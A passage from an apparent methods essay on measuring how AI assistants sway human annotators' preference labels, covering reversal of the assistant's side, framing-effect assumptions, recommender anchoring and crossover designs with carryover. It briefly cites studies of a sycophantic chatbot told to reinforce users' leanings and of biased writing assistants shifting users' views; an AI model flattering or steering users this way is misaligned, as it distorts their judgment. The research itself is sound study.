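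It still isn't strong evidence. The standard is other people's preferences, so a participant with an unusual but genuine preference counts as wrong. A list of claims also draws attention to content and away from tone and style, which Shi and colleagues acknowledge the tool is poorly suited to judging. Someone who would have picked the warmer answer might therefore pick the more informative one. If the original annotators also favored informative answers, this shift would count as greater accuracy. The study used only ten pairs, too few to tell how often this happens.

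*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes a case in which raters judged which of two replies, A or B, was better attuned to the user. The original participant and all three unassisted raters preferred A. Three other raters, who saw a checklist that an AI had already filled in, all chose B. The paper notes that none of the raters saw the earlier conversation, so the assisted raters' disagreement with the original participant can't establish that they reasoned badly.

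Chance could also explain this split. The three unassisted raters each reported 50% confidence, and if all six people had flipped coins, the two groups would have split like this on about one pair in 32. The paper singled out this pair because the assisted raters did worse on it. Among many close calls, a few such reversals would occur even if the checklist had no effect.

Written arguments can affect ratings without changing the average much. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate the plausibility of answers to common-sense questions on a five-point scale. Some raters also saw GPT-4o's argument for the answer. Across all answers, these arguments raised the average rating by 0.1 points on one set of questions and left it unchanged on the other.

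The arguments did, however, raise ratings of wrong answers by almost half a point and lower ratings of right ones by 0.26 and 0.44 points on the two sets. Palta and colleagues suggest that ratings of right answers fell because defending something obvious makes people doubt it. The unassisted ratings came from an earlier study, so differences between the two groups of raters may have contributed. But a group that was simply more generous or more severe would have rated both kinds of answer higher or both lower.

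### Is the unassisted majority right?

A defender of assistance could object that all these comparisons treat unassisted labels as the natural state of human judgment, when people working alone may be worse at the task. In the New York data, GPT-4 and Llama matched each other better (F1 of 0.62) than either matched the unassisted crowd. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowdworkers agreed with human coders less than language models did. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that combined AI and human curation reproduced a set of trusted preference labels better than people working without AI help did, especially on objective questions.

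The objection is good, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. Two language models may agree because they make the same mistakes. The annotators behind Skywork-Reward-V2's trusted labels also had AI help, which could tilt those labels toward assisted judgments. Still, unassisted majorities can be fragile. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed highly inconsistent annotators from their analysis, the majority's harm judgment flipped for 18.6% of prompts, though some of those annotators may have seemed inconsistent only because they noticed real differences between similar prompts.

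Noise in the unassisted group could make revelation a plausible explanation, depending on the kind of noise. If people make random errors less than half the time, and equally often in both directions, the majority of a large group already chooses the option most of its members prefer. An assistant that only prevents such errors would make a 74% majority larger, and could reverse a majority only by chance in a group as small as five.

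Oversights are different because they all shift the result in the same direction. Suppose 70% of annotators would apply "Basing decisions on data" to a quote if they thought about it, but 40% of them overlook the tag in a list of 20. Only 42% apply it, so it fails the majority vote. If a suggestion reminds everyone of the tag, 70% apply it and it passes. The increase from 4 quotes to 19 could therefore be revelation, and so could the switch to B in the smartphone example if most readers had missed how pushy answer A is.

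A third group of annotators would help test whether the unassisted group overlooked some tags. The third group would get no suggestions but would have to answer yes or no for every tag. If their labels resembled the assisted group's, overlooked tags would explain much of the effect, although a direct question may itself prompt some people to say yes. If their labels stayed close to the ordinary unassisted group's, the suggestions must have done more than remind people of the tags.

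## What can be learned by reversing which option the assistant favors?

Researchers can also give annotators an assistant and vary which answer it supports. For each pair of answers, they randomly assign annotators to read a critique favoring A or one favoring B, while a third group labels the pair unassisted. In the smartphone example, the critique praising A as candid would support A, and the one criticizing A for lecturing would support B. A consistent annotator would give the same label after either critique, while a follower would pick whichever answer the critique supports.

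### Letting chance pick the side

Annotators' agreement with an ordinary assistant is weak evidence that it influenced them, because the assistant doesn't choose which option to favor at random. An assistant that usually favors the better answer will agree with careful annotators even if they ignore it. An assistant may also adapt to the annotator. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants indicated which way they were leaning on a decision before discussing it with a chatbot, and one version of the chatbot was instructed to make them feel confident in that leaning. Such advice would match most people's decisions even if it had no effect on them.

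Random sides remove both problems. They also let researchers estimate how often each annotator follows the assistant. Someone who ignores it will still agree with it on about half of the pairs. If an annotator follows it on a fraction *f* of pairs and ignores it on the rest, the expected rate of agreement is

$$f + \frac{1-f}{2} = \frac{1+f}{2}$$

An annotator who agrees with the assistant on 70 of 100 pairs therefore follows it about 40% of the time, with a margin of error of about 18 percentage points.

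Researchers also have to check that the assistant argues for its assigned side. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues had GPT-3 suggest text to people writing about whether social media is good for society. In early trials, the model drifted toward the writer's opinion if the writer argued strongly for the other side, so the researchers added a second hidden instruction. In the experiment, 86% of the full sentences GPT-3 suggested supported the assigned side, but only 62% of the sentences it completed for participants did. Lapses like these make an assistant look less influential than a fully one-sided one would be.

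The design is also somewhat unrealistic, because the assistant will support the worse answer about half the time. Annotators who notice may stop trusting it, and the experiment would then understate how much they follow a normally reliable assistant. Using pairs of answers that reasonable people disagree about should reduce this problem.

### Goldin and Reck's four assumptions

Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, worked out what data of this kind can show about preferences. Their opening example is an internet company that wants to use its customers' data. Suppose 40% of customers allow this when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out to refuse. The default is a frame, a feature of how a choice is presented that should not affect which option people prefer. In assisted labeling, the frame is which option the assistant favors.

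In notation adapted from theirs, 1 stands for a label of A and 0 for a label of B. *Y*(1) is the label an annotator would give if the assistant favored A, and *Y*(0) is the label they would give if it favored B. *D* is the option the assistant actually favored (1 for A, 0 for B), and *T* is the answer the annotator prefers. For each annotator, researchers observe *D* and one of the two labels, but never *T*.

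| Assumption | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Frame separability | What the annotator prefers does not depend on the assistant's side | *T* is the same for *D* = 0 and *D* = 1 |
| Frame exogeneity | The assistant's side is unrelated to how annotators would respond | (*Y*(0), *Y*(1)) is independent of *D* |
| Consistency principle | Anyone who would choose the same answer either way prefers that answer | If *Y*(0) = *Y*(1), then *Y* = *T* |
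| Frame monotonicity | The assistant never pushes anyone away from the side it favors | *Y*(1) ≥ *Y*(0) for everyone |

Random assignment guarantees frame exogeneity, but the other three assumptions can fail. The consistency principle fails if an annotator makes the same mistake in both conditions. For example, someone who always clicks the answer on the left would count as consistent without having read either answer.

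### What 65% and 40% imply

Suppose 1,000 annotators judge the smartphone pair, and 65% choose A when the assistant favors A, while 40% choose A when it favors B. Under monotonicity, the 40% who choose A against the assistant's advice would also have chosen it with the assistant's support, so they choose A whichever option it favors. Likewise, the 35% who choose B when the assistant favors A would choose B either way. The remaining 25% follow the assistant. Random assignment allows this subtraction even though each annotator saw only one critique.

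Among the consistent annotators, the share who prefer A is

$$\frac{\bar{Y}(0)}{\bar{Y}(0) + 1 - \bar{Y}(1)} = \frac{0.40}{0.40 + 0.35} \approx 0.53$$

where a bar means the average label in a condition. The share of all annotators who prefer A must lie between 40%, if every follower prefers B, and 65%, if every follower prefers A. With 500 people in each condition, chance adds a margin of error of about four points to each of these limits and about six points to the share of followers.

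The unassisted group shows how much each critique changed people's choices. If 52% of that group choose A, the two critiques changed the choices of about equal numbers of people. If 64% do, the critique of A accounts for nearly all of the difference. An unassisted share well above 65% would suggest that even a case for A makes people less likely to choose it. Palta and colleagues similarly found that arguments for correct answers lowered those answers' plausibility ratings.

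The same arithmetic applies to an experiment on moral advice. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, asked people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a trolley that would kill five others. Participants first read advice from ChatGPT for or against pushing. When the advice included an argument, 70% judged pushing right after advice in favor and 27% after advice against. Under monotonicity, 27% would approve whichever advice they read, 30% would never approve, and 43% followed the advice. Without the argument, the figures were 77% and 23%, implying that 54% followed it.

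These shares may be too high. Krügel and colleagues analyzed only people who could later identify both the advisor and its advice, and people who ignored the advice were probably more likely to forget it. After these exclusions, the sample included 681 people who had read advice to push and 588 who had read advice not to, including those who thought a human had written it. If the researchers assigned people evenly, chance would rarely produce so large an imbalance, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. The experiment also did not include a group without advice, though Krügel and colleagues note that most people normally judge pushing wrong.

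Random slips are less of a problem here than in a count of changed labels. Suppose 80% of annotators prefer A, and all of them ignore the assistant and slip 10% of the time. Then 74% choose A in both conditions, and the calculation correctly finds no followers. But slips still bias the estimated preference toward an even split, in this case from 80% to 74%.

### When some annotators react against the assistant

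Monotonicity fails if some people choose A only when the assistant favors B. Goldin and Reck call them frame-defiers. The researcher can't identify them from the two percentages, since very different mixtures of people produce the same result:

| Share of annotators | Nobody reacts against the assistant | 10% do | 35% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always choose A | 40% | 30% | 5% |
| Always choose B | 35% | 25% | 0% |
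| Follow the assistant | 25% | 35% | 60% |
| React against it | 0% | 10% | 35% |
| Choose A when the assistant favors A | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| Choose A when it favors B | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Prefer A, among consistent annotators | 53% | 55% | 100% |

The 25-point difference between conditions is the share of annotators who follow the assistant minus the share who react against it, so the assistant's influence could be much larger than 25 points. The limits on the overall preference also become nearly useless, since anywhere from 5% to 100% of annotators could prefer A. But people who react against the assistant can only bias the estimate for consistent annotators toward an even split, so at least 53% of consistent annotators still prefer A.

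Some people resist good advice, but this alone doesn't make them frame-defiers. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants in the treatment group followed AI recommendations 4.5 points less often. They knew the recommendations were 85% accurate, and the answers they gave instead were right only about a quarter of the time. A person who sticks to their own answer whatever the AI recommends is consistent, and monotonicity fails only if the recommendation itself drives them to the opposite answer.

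Goldin and Reck suggest looking for subgroups in which the effect is reversed. In labeling, annotators who distrust AI would be the obvious group to check. If they chose A less often when the assistant favored A than when it favored B, monotonicity would be false. Finding no reversal wouldn't prove monotonicity, because people who follow the assistant could outnumber those who react against it in every subgroup.

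### Followers may want something different

Followers may not have the same preferences as everyone else, so the share of them who prefer A may not be 53%. Goldin and Reck's data on pensions give a reason for caution. In 1998, a large American firm switched from asking new employees to opt in to its pension plan to enrolling them by default, and enrollment rose from 49% to 86%. About 63% of employees were therefore consistent, and 78% of those preferred to enroll.

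Goldin and Reck first estimated what the other employees preferred by matching them to consistent employees of similar pay, age, sex and race, which gave 71% in favor of enrolling. A model in which employees with weaker preferences are more likely to accept the default gave 56%. The followers in a labeling experiment could differ from the consistent labelers in the same way, for instance if people who favor B tend to favor it only slightly.

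To learn more, Goldin and Reck propose randomly varying something that affects how easily people follow the frame but not what they prefer. Time pressure is one possibility. Suppose that with extra time, 50% of annotators choose A when the assistant favors A and 45% do when it favors B. The share of followers falls from 25% to 5%. The share who always choose A rises from 40% to 45%, and the share who always choose B rises from 35% to 50%. Only a quarter of the 20% who stopped following prefer A. The overall share who prefer A therefore lies between 45% and 50%, even though most of the originally consistent annotators preferred it.

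This works only if time is randomly assigned and extra time doesn't change what anyone prefers. An annotator who forms a preference while thinking violates the second condition. In the social media experiment, the side the assistant favored had about twice as much effect on people who finished their posts in under 160 seconds as on those who took four to six minutes. But participants set their own pace, and the slower writers may have started with firmer opinions.

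### Ratings after a manipulated prediction

Recommender systems predict how much a person will like a film or a product, and researchers can secretly raise or lower the prediction before showing it. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues ran three experiments of this kind in *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects* (2011). In the first, 206 people watched the same unfamiliar sitcom episode and rated it from one to five stars. Most saw an invented prediction of either 1.5 or 4.5 stars, supposedly tailored to them, while a control group saw no prediction.

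The second experiment had 197 participants and used a working recommender system. The researchers raised its predictions by 1.5 stars, lowered them by 1.5 stars, or left them unchanged. In the third, 61 people rated jokes, and the changes to the predictions ranged from −1.5 to +1.5 stars. The last two rows below give the average difference between people's ratings and the system's original predictions.

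| Experiment | After a low prediction | No prediction shown | After a high prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sitcom, prediction shown before viewing | 2.78 stars | 3.22 stars | 3.48 stars |
| TV shows, prediction changed by 1.5 stars | −0.12 | +0.14 | +0.40 |
| Jokes, prediction changed by 1.5 stars | −0.53 | −0.04 | +0.53 |

In the two television experiments, the high and low conditions differed by 0.71 and 0.53 standard deviations, which are medium to large effects. In the joke experiment, ratings moved by about 0.35 stars on average for every star added to or taken from the prediction. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), the journal article on these experiments, describes the displayed rating as an anchor for the viewer's "constructed preference".

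The averages aren't enough to support that interpretation. Ratings would move by 0.35 stars for each star of change in the displayed rating if everyone's opinion of every joke shifted slightly. They would move by the same amount if people complied on 35% of the jokes, copying the displayed rating, and ignored it on the rest. Both patterns produce the straight-line relationship that Adomavicius and colleagues found.

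The timing of the prediction is more informative. Some participants in the sitcom experiment saw the prediction only after the episode, and the high and low groups still differed by 0.55 stars, compared with 0.70 when it came first. The difference between those two gaps was not significant. The prediction could therefore change ratings without changing how people experienced the episode. Learning is also an unlikely explanation, because people who had just watched the episode could learn almost nothing about it from the prediction. The prediction probably affected people while they were deciding on a rating, when either compliance or construction could occur.

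Varying trust might distinguish compliance from construction, since people should copy a system less if they think it is unreliable. When the researchers described the system as an early test version, the gap shrank from 0.70 to 0.25 stars and was no longer significant. They concluded that perceived reliability matters. It may, but with about 30 people per group, the difference between the two gaps could easily be due to chance. Even if the difference is real, lower trust could weaken construction as well as compliance.

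Individual results from the joke experiment are also relevant to monotonicity. The correlation between the change in the prediction and the change in a person's rating averaged 0.37 but ranged from −0.27 to 0.87. A negative correlation could mean that someone reacted against the predictions. But with only 40 jokes per person, a few people who ignored the predictions could have had correlations that low by chance.

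### Replications and a warning about counting matches

An earlier experiment found the same pattern for films that people had already seen and rated. According to Adomavicius and colleagues, *Is seeing believing?* (Cosley, Lam and colleagues, 2003) found that people re-rated films consistently when they saw no prediction. When they saw a prediction one star above or below their original rating, their new ratings moved in that direction. The system therefore influenced even people who had already recorded an opinion, although some may have remembered the films poorly.

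*Reducing Recommender System Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019) also found the effect with all seven ways it tested of displaying predictions for jokes. The researchers raised or lowered predictions by one star. The gap between the high and low conditions ranged from 0.45 stars for a simple two-way recommendation to 0.80 for a precise number. On jokes with no displayed prediction, people's ratings differed from the system's hidden predictions by only 0.005 stars on average, so the recommender's original predictions were not systematically too high or too low.

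Developers can't correct individual ratings by subtracting the average effect from each one. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* found that correcting ratings afterward worked poorly, probably because the effect varies widely between people and items. Likewise, subtracting 25 points in the smartphone example would correct the total without showing which labels to change.

Köcher, Jannach and colleagues (2016) provide independent evidence in *Investigating Mere-Presence Effects of Recommendations on the Consumer Choice Process*. They asked people to choose a backpack or a hotel from a fictitious online shop and showed half of them a randomly chosen recommendation. About as many people picked the recommended item as would be expected by chance (6.7% for backpacks and 3.8% for hotels). But people who saw a lighter backpack recommended chose backpacks averaging 2.26 kilograms,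 compared with 2.60 kilograms for those who saw a heavier one.

A researcher who counted only exact matches would have concluded that the recommendations had no effect. The choices were hypothetical and most participants were students, but the same mistake is possible in any labeling task with more than two possible answers. For example, an annotator who rejects a suggested harm rating of 90 out of 100 may still give a 70 instead of the 50 they would have given without the suggestion.

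### Did the followers comply or change their minds?

Frame separability assumes that each annotator prefers the same answer whichever side the assistant takes. If assistance constructs preferences, some annotators' preferences change with the assistant's side, so they have no single preference for the researcher to recover. For these annotators, the range from 40% to 65% does not contain an unknown true value. Goldin and Reck acknowledge this possibility and write that anyone who thinks inconsistent people lack a preference worth counting can stop at the estimate for consistent people.

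The assumption also fails if annotators learn different facts from the two critiques. Goldin and Reck point out that choosing hot chocolate in winter and ice cream in summer is not a framing effect, because the season gives people a good reason to want something different. Similarly, if only the critique favoring B mentions that the medical guideline doesn't exist, annotators in the two conditions may have good reason to disagree. Both critiques should therefore contain the same facts.

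Even then, an annotator may treat the recommendation as evidence about which answer is better. Goldin and Reck faced a similar problem because employees could have taken automatic enrollment as advice from their employer. They thought this unlikely, partly because employees who had not been automatically enrolled didn't move their contributions to the default rate. An AI assistant's recommendation is meant as advice, so researchers would have to make it uninformative, for example by telling annotators that the recommended answer was chosen at random.

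Annotators can also appear to follow an assistant that only reveals their preferences. Suppose again that 80% of annotators prefer A and everyone slips 10% of the time, but that a critique supporting the answer someone prefers cuts their slips to 2%, while a critique supporting the other answer has no effect. About 80% of annotators then choose A when the assistant favors A, and 72% do when it favors B. By the same calculation, 8% of annotators follow the assistant, although no one's preference changed.

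Conversely, labels that stay the same after the reversal don't prove that the preference existed before the assistance. If both critiques discuss accuracy and neither mentions tone, they may lead an annotator who had no settled view to judge by accuracy and choose the same answer either way. Reversing the assistant's side would not reveal this influence. A comparison with the unassisted group might, if the new preferences mostly favored the same answer.

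In the trolley study, advice without an argument influenced people about as much as advice with one, so they probably didn't learn much from the argument. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people followed the advice because it was an easy way out of the dilemma, then found reasons for it. Among people who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than those who thought identically worded advice came from a moral advisor. But someone who follows advice because it is easy may come to believe the answer or may only report it.

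The social media experiment provides better evidence that some people changed their minds. Jakesch and colleagues randomly assigned 1,506 people to write with an assistant that praised social media, one that criticized it, or no assistant. Sentences praising social media were about twice as common with the favorable assistant as with none, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. People accepting suggestions to finish quickly could explain part of that. But in a survey after the writing task, which people answered without suggestions, 45% of those who had used the favorable assistant called social media good for society, compared with 35% of the unassisted group. The critical assistant moved answers the other way by a similar amount.

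*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two later experiments, with 2,582 people, in which attitudes also moved toward the assistant's side. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). In the original experiment, the survey effects were small, about a fifth of a standard deviation in each direction. Jakesch and colleagues could not determine whether people had learned new arguments, deferred to an assistant they considered knowledgeable, or inferred their opinions from what they had just written. A survey in the same sitting also can't show whether people keep the new view.

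## How should assisted and unassisted conditions be counterbalanced?

Comparing one group of annotators with another gives an average effect but little information about any one person. Researchers can instead use a crossover design, in which each person labels some pairs with the assistant and others without it. This design can also require fewer annotators, because comparing people with themselves removes much of the variation between them. For example, some annotators nearly always prefer firm advice and others almost never do, which makes the assistant's effect harder to detect in a comparison between groups.

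A crossover, in which every annotator works both with and without the assistant, needs (1 − ρ)/2 times as many annotators as a design in which each works in only one condition, where ρ is the correlation between the same annotator's results in the two conditions. For example, researchers might measure the percentage of pairs in which each annotator chooses the firmer answer. If those percentages have a standard deviation of 20 points across annotators and ρ is 0.5, estimating the assistant's effect to within about four points takes 100 annotators in a crossover, compared with 400 if each works in one condition. *Design, Analysis, and Reporting of Crossover Trials for Inclusion in a Meta-Analysis* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2015) reports that crossover trials in medicine can likewise need less than half as many patients.

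A crossover also gives some idea of how the effect varies between annotators, although with 20 pairs per condition the margin of error on one annotator's effect is about 30 percentage points.

### Randomizing the order and the items together

An annotator who sees the same pair twice may remember the first answer and repeat it, so using a different set of pairs for each condition is safer. But the sets may not be equivalent. If people choose the firmer answer eight percentage points more often in set 1 than in set 2, and everyone has help with set 1, the assistant will appear to raise that rate by eight points more than it does. The order of the conditions matters too, because annotators get tired and also get better with practice.

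Counterbalancing means randomizing the order of the conditions, and the items used in each, so that neither favors one condition. With two orders and two sets of pairs, this takes four groups:

| Group | Period one | Period two |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Assisted, set 1 | Unassisted, set 2 |
| 2 | Assisted, set 2 | Unassisted, set 1 |
| 3 | Unassisted, set 1 | Assisted, set 2 |
| 4 | Unassisted, set 2 | Assisted, set 1 |

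If the groups are equal in size, each condition occurs equally often with each set and in each period. An unusual set or fatigue in the second period then affects the assisted and unassisted averages equally. This works only for averages, so an annotator in group 1 who chose the firmer answer more often with help may have been responding to set 1 instead.

Guglielmi, Arnoudova and colleagues (2025), in *How do Copilot Suggestions Impact Developers' Frustration and Productivity?*, planned to divide at least 32 programmers into these four groups, with two coding tasks in place of the two sets. *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception* (2026) used the same scheme. In a labeling study, *AnnoABSA* (2026), eight expert annotators tagged sentiment with AI suggestions on one day and without them on another, and the researchers varied which came first. Eight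 people are enough to balance the order, but with so few, the groups could still differ by chance.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (Broccia, Arora and colleagues, 2026) varied the order of the conditions but not the order of the documents. In the study, 34 students looked for flaws, such as vague or contradictory wording, in written specifications for video games. Each student worked once with ChatGPT and once without it, a week apart, and half started with ChatGPT. But everyone inspected the specification for Arkanoid first and the one for Snake second. Scores rose in the second session, which the researchers attribute to learning. The two documents were similar in length and number of flaws, but the flaws in Snake may still have been easier to spot.

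### What counterbalancing assumes

Balancing order and items does not guarantee a correct estimate. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, explain why by considering the outcomes each person would produce under different sequences of conditions. In period one, let *Y*₁(1) be an annotator's outcome with the assistant and *Y*₁(0) the outcome without it. In period two, the outcome may depend on both periods. *Y*₂(0,1) is the outcome for someone who worked alone and then had help, and *Y*₂(1,0) is the outcome for someone who had help and then lost it. The average difference between conditions in each period is

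$$\tau_1 = E[Y_1(1) - Y_1(0)], \qquad \tau_2 = E[Y_2(0,1) - Y_2(1,0)]$$

where *E* means the average over annotators. The period-one difference is an ordinary randomized comparison. In period two, however, the two groups differ in their history as well as in whether they now have the assistant. Nobody in this design works alone twice or has help twice, so the data contain no groups with matching histories.

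Researchers usually pool the two periods to make use of all the labels. Ho and Min prove that the standard pooled estimate is a weighted average:

$$\hat{\tau}_{\text{pooled}} = q\,\hat{\tau}_1 + (1-q)\,\hat{\tau}_2$$

The weight *q* lies between 0 and 1, and is one half if everyone completes both periods and the analysis adjusts only for the period. Pooling is therefore safe if the period-two difference also measures the assistant's effect. Whether it does depends on carryover, the effect of an earlier condition on later answers.

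Ho and Min measure carryover against an imaginary annotator who joins the study in period two with no earlier exposure. Let *C*(1→0) be the average carryover from assisted into unassisted work and *C*(0→1) the carryover in the other direction. Then

$$\tau_2 = (\text{effect without earlier exposure}) + C(0 \to 1) - C(1 \to 0)$$

Carryover cancels out of the comparison between conditions if it is the same in both directions. Suppose fresh annotators choose the firmer answer 65% of the time with assistance and 50% without it, and a tiring first period lowers both figures by four points. In the second period, the figures are then 61% and 46%, still 15 points apart.

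The proof further assumes that the condition assigned in period one doesn't change who is available in period two, or what they are like, in ways that affect their labels. This assumption fails if annotators who found unassisted work tedious don't come back. The proof also assumes that outcomes drift over time by the same amount in both conditions.

Ho and Min illustrate unequal carryover with an invented opioid painkiller. It works well, but patients who switch from it to a placebo suffer withdrawal so severe that their pain is far worse than if they had never taken it. Patients who start on the placebo have no withdrawal. The withdrawal pain falls in the placebo period, so by the formula above the pooled data exaggerate the painkiller's benefit, even though the researchers counterbalanced the order perfectly. (Ho and Min's story ends with regulators deciding that the drug increases pain,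 but their own definitions imply the opposite error.)

### How a lasting influence hides itself

If assistance constructs preferences, it also makes carryover between the conditions unequal. An annotator who reads critiques praising firm advice may come to value firmness and keep choosing firm answers after the critiques stop. An annotator who starts without the assistant has no comparable influence to carry into the assisted period.

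Suppose that in every pair, A gives firm advice and B leaves the decision to the user, as in the smartphone example, and that the assistant always argues for A. These are the percentages of labels that favor A:

| | Period one | Period two |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted annotators | 65% | 65% |
| Unassisted annotators | 50% | 59% |
| Difference | 15 points | 6 points |

The annotators who work unassisted in period two had the assistant in period one, and they choose A nine points more often than the people who worked alone from the start. The assistant's effect on a new annotator is 15 points, but averaging the two differences gives 10.5. The estimate is too low by half the carryover, because the analysis counts the assistant's continuing influence as unassisted judgment.

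If annotators who lost the assistant kept choosing A 65% of the time, the period-two difference would be zero and the pooled estimate would be 7.5 points, half the assistant's actual effect. The estimate would capture the full effect if the assistant's influence ended as soon as it was removed. Li and colleagues describe the same problem in drug trials, where a placebo can seem to work because the real drug hasn't worn off.

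The error can also go the other way. Annotators who resented the assistant might react against its standard after it was removed and choose A only 41% of the time. The period-two difference would then be 24 points, and the pooled estimate would be 19.5.

The example depends on the assistant applying one standard throughout. If it randomly favored firm advice in some pairs and opposed it in others, annotators would have no consistent standard to apply to new pairs, though they could still carry over trust or a habit of reading less closely. To combine a crossover with the reversal design, researchers can therefore give half the annotators an assistant that always argues for A and the other half one that always argues for B.

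Working alone first may also affect how annotators later use the assistant. Those who have already labeled 20 pairs by their own standard may find the assistant easier to ignore. Ho and Min discuss an experiment by Clifford, Sheagley and Piston in which people learned that foreign aid takes less than 1% of the American federal budget and then said whether spending should change. Some had also answered the same question before getting the information. The estimated effect of the information differed substantially in size, but not in direction, between those who had answered beforehand and those who had not.

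### Adding groups that never switch

With only two orders, researchers can't be sure that carryover caused the drop from 15 points to 6. Suppose the assistant has no lasting effect, but practice makes unassisted annotators choose A more often, so that their figure rises from 50% to 59% in period two whether or not they had the assistant in period one. If the assisted figure stays at 65%, the four percentages would be the same.

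Jiang and Ding (2025) prove in *Principled analysis of crossover designs* that this problem holds in general. With two orders and no assumption about carryover, researchers can estimate the period-one effect without bias, but not the period-two effect or the carryover. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because the missing comparisons involve sequences that nobody followed.

The remedy is to add those sequences. Researchers randomly assign some annotators to work alone in both periods and others to have help in both, which makes four groups:

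| Sequence | Period one | Period two |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted, then unassisted | 50% | 50% |
| Assisted, then unassisted | 65% | 59% |
| Unassisted, then assisted | 50% | 65% |
| Assisted, then assisted | 65% | 65% |

The people in the top two rows all work alone in period two and differ only in what they did before, so the carryover into unassisted work is 59 − 50 = 9 points. If practice had caused the rise, the people who never saw the assistant would also have reached 59%, and the estimated carryover would be zero. The bottom two rows give a carryover into assisted work of 65 − 65 = 0, so in this example working alone first did not change how people responded to help.

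In the same table, the effect of assistance in period two is 15 points for people who had previously worked alone (65 − 50) and 6 points for those who had already used the assistant (65 − 59). Because experienced users' labels change less when the assistant is switched off, a developer who ran only that test could easily conclude that the assistant was nearly harmless.

Jiang and Ding trace this four-sequence design to work by Balaam in 1968. Ho and Min get the same design by randomizing each person again in period two, regardless of their condition in period one. Randomizing the order of the two sets of pairs as well makes eight groups. The design still needs many annotators, because the carryover estimate compares different annotators and so loses the crossover's main advantage of comparing each annotator with themselves. With the standard deviation of 20 points assumed earlier, 100 annotators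 in each of the four sequences would give a margin of error of about 5.5 points on the carryover. With 25 in each, it would be about 11 points, too large to distinguish a carryover of nine points from zero.

In return, the design measures carryover. Of the assistant's 15-point effect, 9 points remained after it was removed, on pairs the annotators had never seen with help. This is hard to explain by compliance alone. The carryover could still reflect learning, construction or revelation, and tests after the assistant's removal have to distinguish between them.

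The study of game specifications did not include these groups. Broccia and colleagues estimate that scores improved by about 12% between sessions for students who started alone and by about 7% for those who started with ChatGPT. They suggest that early help slowed learning, which is plausible and would be an important kind of carryover. Their statistical model is meant to separate the effect of order from the effect of having ChatGPT, but with two orders, a student's group and session determine whether they had ChatGPT. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish slower learning from a change in how much ChatGPT helped or hurt between Arkanoid and Snake. A group that worked alone twice would have shown how much students improve without ChatGPT.

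### Waiting for the influence to fade

Many researchers try to prevent carryover with a washout, a gap between conditions meant to let the effects of the first condition fade. The length of this gap varies widely in studies of AI assistance. Guglielmi and colleagues planned 15 minutes, Broccia and colleagues used a week, and Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, left 28 days between sessions of reading knee X-rays. The 28-day study lost 17 of its 68 participants before the end.

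In a drug trial, researchers can base the gap between conditions, or washout, on how quickly the body clears the drug, but there is no comparable figure for how long assistance affects a preference. After a 15-minute break, an annotator may be less tired but will still remember the critiques. After a month, they may have forgotten the wording, but if they have learned to check whether a cited guideline exists, they will probably keep checking. Jiang and Ding list learning and adaptation among the effects that can outlast a washout. Li and colleagues give the extreme example of a vaccine, which makes a crossover trial inappropriate because it changes the patient permanently.

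A washout also removes evidence of how long the assistant's effect lasts. If an assistant constructs preferences that last for a day, a study with a week's gap between conditions would estimate the immediate effect correctly but would not detect that it persisted. Researchers who want to measure persistence should use the four sequences and vary the gap.

They could also avoid carryover by ignoring period two. The first-period comparison is unbiased whatever happens later, but it throws away half the labels. A planned between-person design, in which each annotator works in one condition throughout, makes the same comparison without the waste. Schroeder and colleagues did this in their study of suggested tags. This is how the designs compare on the example:

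| Design | Estimated effect | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Two orders, pooled | 10.5 points | Hides half the carryover |
| Two orders, with a washout that halves the carryover | 12.75 points | Still biased, and more people drop out |
| Two orders, period one only | 15 points | Discards half the labels |
| Between-person | 15 points | Needs more annotators for the same precision |
| Four sequences | 15 points, and 9 points of carryover | Needs many annotators to measure the carryover well |

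Some statisticians think that the worry about carryover is overdone. Willan and Pater (1986), in *Carryover and the two-period crossover clinical trial*, calculated how much carryover it would take to make a between-person design preferable, and concluded that in many situations so much is unlikely. *Using the Maximum Test Statistic in the Two-Period Crossover Clinical Trial* gives their condition. The pooled crossover has a better chance of detecting an effect than the first period alone if

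$$\frac{\text{carryover}}{\text{effect}} < 2 - \sqrt{2(1-\rho)}$$

In the example, the ratio is 9/15 = 0.6. With a correlation of 0.5, the right side is 1, so the crossover has more power. That is a good argument for it if the only question is whether the assistant has any effect, but a much weaker one if the size of the effect matters. With 100 annotators, the pooled estimate is 10.5 points with a margin of error of about 4, so its confidence interval runs from about 6.6 to 14.4 and excludes the true effect of 15. The first-period estimate is less precise, with a margin of error of about 8, but it is centered on 15.

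Counterbalancing gets harder as the number of conditions grows. *AI Knows Best?* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) had 95 people judge whether tutors had praised students effectively. Each person judged 20 responses with each of five interfaces, one without AI and four with different forms of AI help. The researchers balanced the interfaces' positions in the sequence and randomized the responses. Participants recruited online were right 71% of the time without AI and 74 to 77% of the time with it.

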